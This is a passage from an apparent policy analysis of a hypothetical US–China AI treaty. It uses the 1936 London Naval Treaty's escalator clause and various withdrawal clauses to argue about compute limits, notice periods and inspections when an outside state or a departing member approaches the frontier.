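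One was automatic. Article 4 limited battleship guns to 14 inches, but raised the limit to 16 inches if any party to the Washington treaty had not accepted the lower figure by 1 April 1937. Japan refused on 27 March, according to Hansard (1937), and the higher limit applied without a vote. In June the United States asked the other naval powers to keep to 14 inches anyway (U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham)*). Japan would not, and in July the US government announced 16-inch guns for its two new battleships, as Papers Past's *MOUNTING BIG GUNS* reported. The change was easy for the US Navy because it had designed the ships to take guns of either size, according to History of War's *North Carolina class battleships*.

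The other was Article 25, the escalator clause. If an outside country authorised, built or acquired a ship beyond the treaty's limits, any party could depart from them as far as it thought its security required. It first had to tell the others what it planned and why, consult them on keeping the departure small, and wait three months.

By March 1937, reports had reached Washington that Japan planned 45,000-ton ships with 18-inch guns, against a treaty limit of 35,000 tons (U.S. Naval Institute, *United States*, 1937). In February 1938 Britain, France and the United States asked Japan to disclose its plans, and Japan refused. The American Secretary of State, Cordell Hull, privately conceded that the condition in Article 25 might not have been met. He wrote that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of a ship beyond the limits, but that Japan's secrecy itself affected American security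 (Hull, *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, 1938). Britain argued in its formal notice that, since Japan would not deny the reports, it had to treat them as substantially correct (Papers Past, *NAVAL FORCE*). Japan was in fact building the Yamato class, with guns of the reported size.

Hull had not wanted any new upper limit, but after three months of talks the three governments agreed on 45,000 tons and signed the agreement on 30 June 1938. According to Hansard (1938), this was more than Britain wanted but the lowest figure they could agree on. Britain said it would stay at 40,000 tons for the time being. The consultation period therefore preserved a common limit, though at a level acceptable to the party that wanted the most freedom.

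### If an outside state approaches the frontier

An AI treaty between the United States and China could face the same problem if a third country began building data centres for frontier training. The two members might then need to allow themselves larger training runs, but they would have much less reason to relax inspection. Inspection does not stop a data centre from working, and each member would still worry that the other was using the outsider as an excuse.

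The London treaty made a similar distinction. A country that used the escalator clause no longer had to wait the usual four months before starting to build a ship, but still had to send the other parties its specifications first. An AI treaty could likewise remove waiting periods and raise the compute limit while keeping reports and inspections. It might suspend access to particular records if they were at serious risk of leaking to the outsider.

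Drafters would have to define what counts as evidence about a country that admits no inspectors. Hull's telegram shows how far governments may stretch a condition that requires proof. A better condition might be a joint estimate of the outsider's chips, with any refusal to answer questions counting against the outsider. A member that wanted larger training runs could exaggerate the threat, or create it by selling chips to the outsider. The treaty should therefore bar a member from invoking the clause over chips it supplied. Three months of consultation may be too long at the recent pace of AI progress.

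### Why withdrawal limits every tier

A ratchet clause can't keep raising the burden on a state that is free to leave. Because states can withdraw, Gan's participation limit of 0.0556 findings per month applies throughout the treaty's life, not only at signing.

Gan does not include a penalty for leaving, but it is easy to add one. If withdrawal costs a country P in sanctions or lost trust, it will accept monitoring up to

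m ≤ (C − R + P) / η

With the baseline values, a P of about 0.3 raises the limit to 0.067, roughly what deterrence requires at month 24. A penalty worth a fifth of the gain from cooperation could therefore extend the agreement by about five months.

Making exit too hard may discourage states from joining. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) summarises the theory that a right to leave protects a state if its circumstances change, while a long notice period protects the other members from sudden opportunism. Exit rules vary widely. According to Huikuri (2023), a country can leave the International Monetary Fund at any time, but the Energy Charter Treaty continues to protect existing investments for 20 years after a member withdraws.

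Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawing from an AI agreement, so that members can leave in time to stay ahead if an outside state obtains enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and begins building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, and the fastest planned gigawatt-scale site would take twelve. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements. Finke assumes that members can't reliably predict or prevent the outsider's growth, and would not recommend a withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of reaching the frontier.

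### Inspections during the notice period

This reasoning is about protecting members from an outsider, but they also need protection from a member that is leaving. At month 24 of Gan's pause, a follower needs 5.74 months to catch up in secret. If inspections stopped on the day it gave notice, a four-month notice period would let it work unobserved for about 70% of that time. With twelve months' notice, it could finish catching up while the leader was still bound by the pause. Longer notice therefore helps the remaining state only if inspections continue.

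Both states should stay under the full rules until the notice expires, and no pending step should lapse because one of them is leaving. If the departing state bars inspectors, the other should be free to restart immediately. The Washington Naval Treaty, for example, still applied for two years after Japan gave notice, according to an American statement reproduced by ibiblio. A notice period also allows time for diplomacy. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993 and reversed the decision before it took effect, although it withdrew in 2003.

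*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would go much further. A departing state would have to give 12 months' notice and, under supervision, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. If it tried to build superintelligence, it could still face sanctions, sabotage or even military action. The draft acknowledges that its drafters did not readily find withdrawal provisions this strict in older treaties. A government determined to build advanced AI would be unlikely to surrender its chips when it left, so the provision would work mainly as a threat.

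A more modest treaty could require a final count of chips and let inspectors keep visiting the declared data centres for a year after withdrawal, on the model of the Energy Charter Treaty. Without these measures, the remaining state could soon lose track of its rival. By June 1937, five months after the Washington treaty lapsed, Britain was no longer exchanging information with Japan and had not been told what battleships Japan intended to build, according to Hansard (1937).
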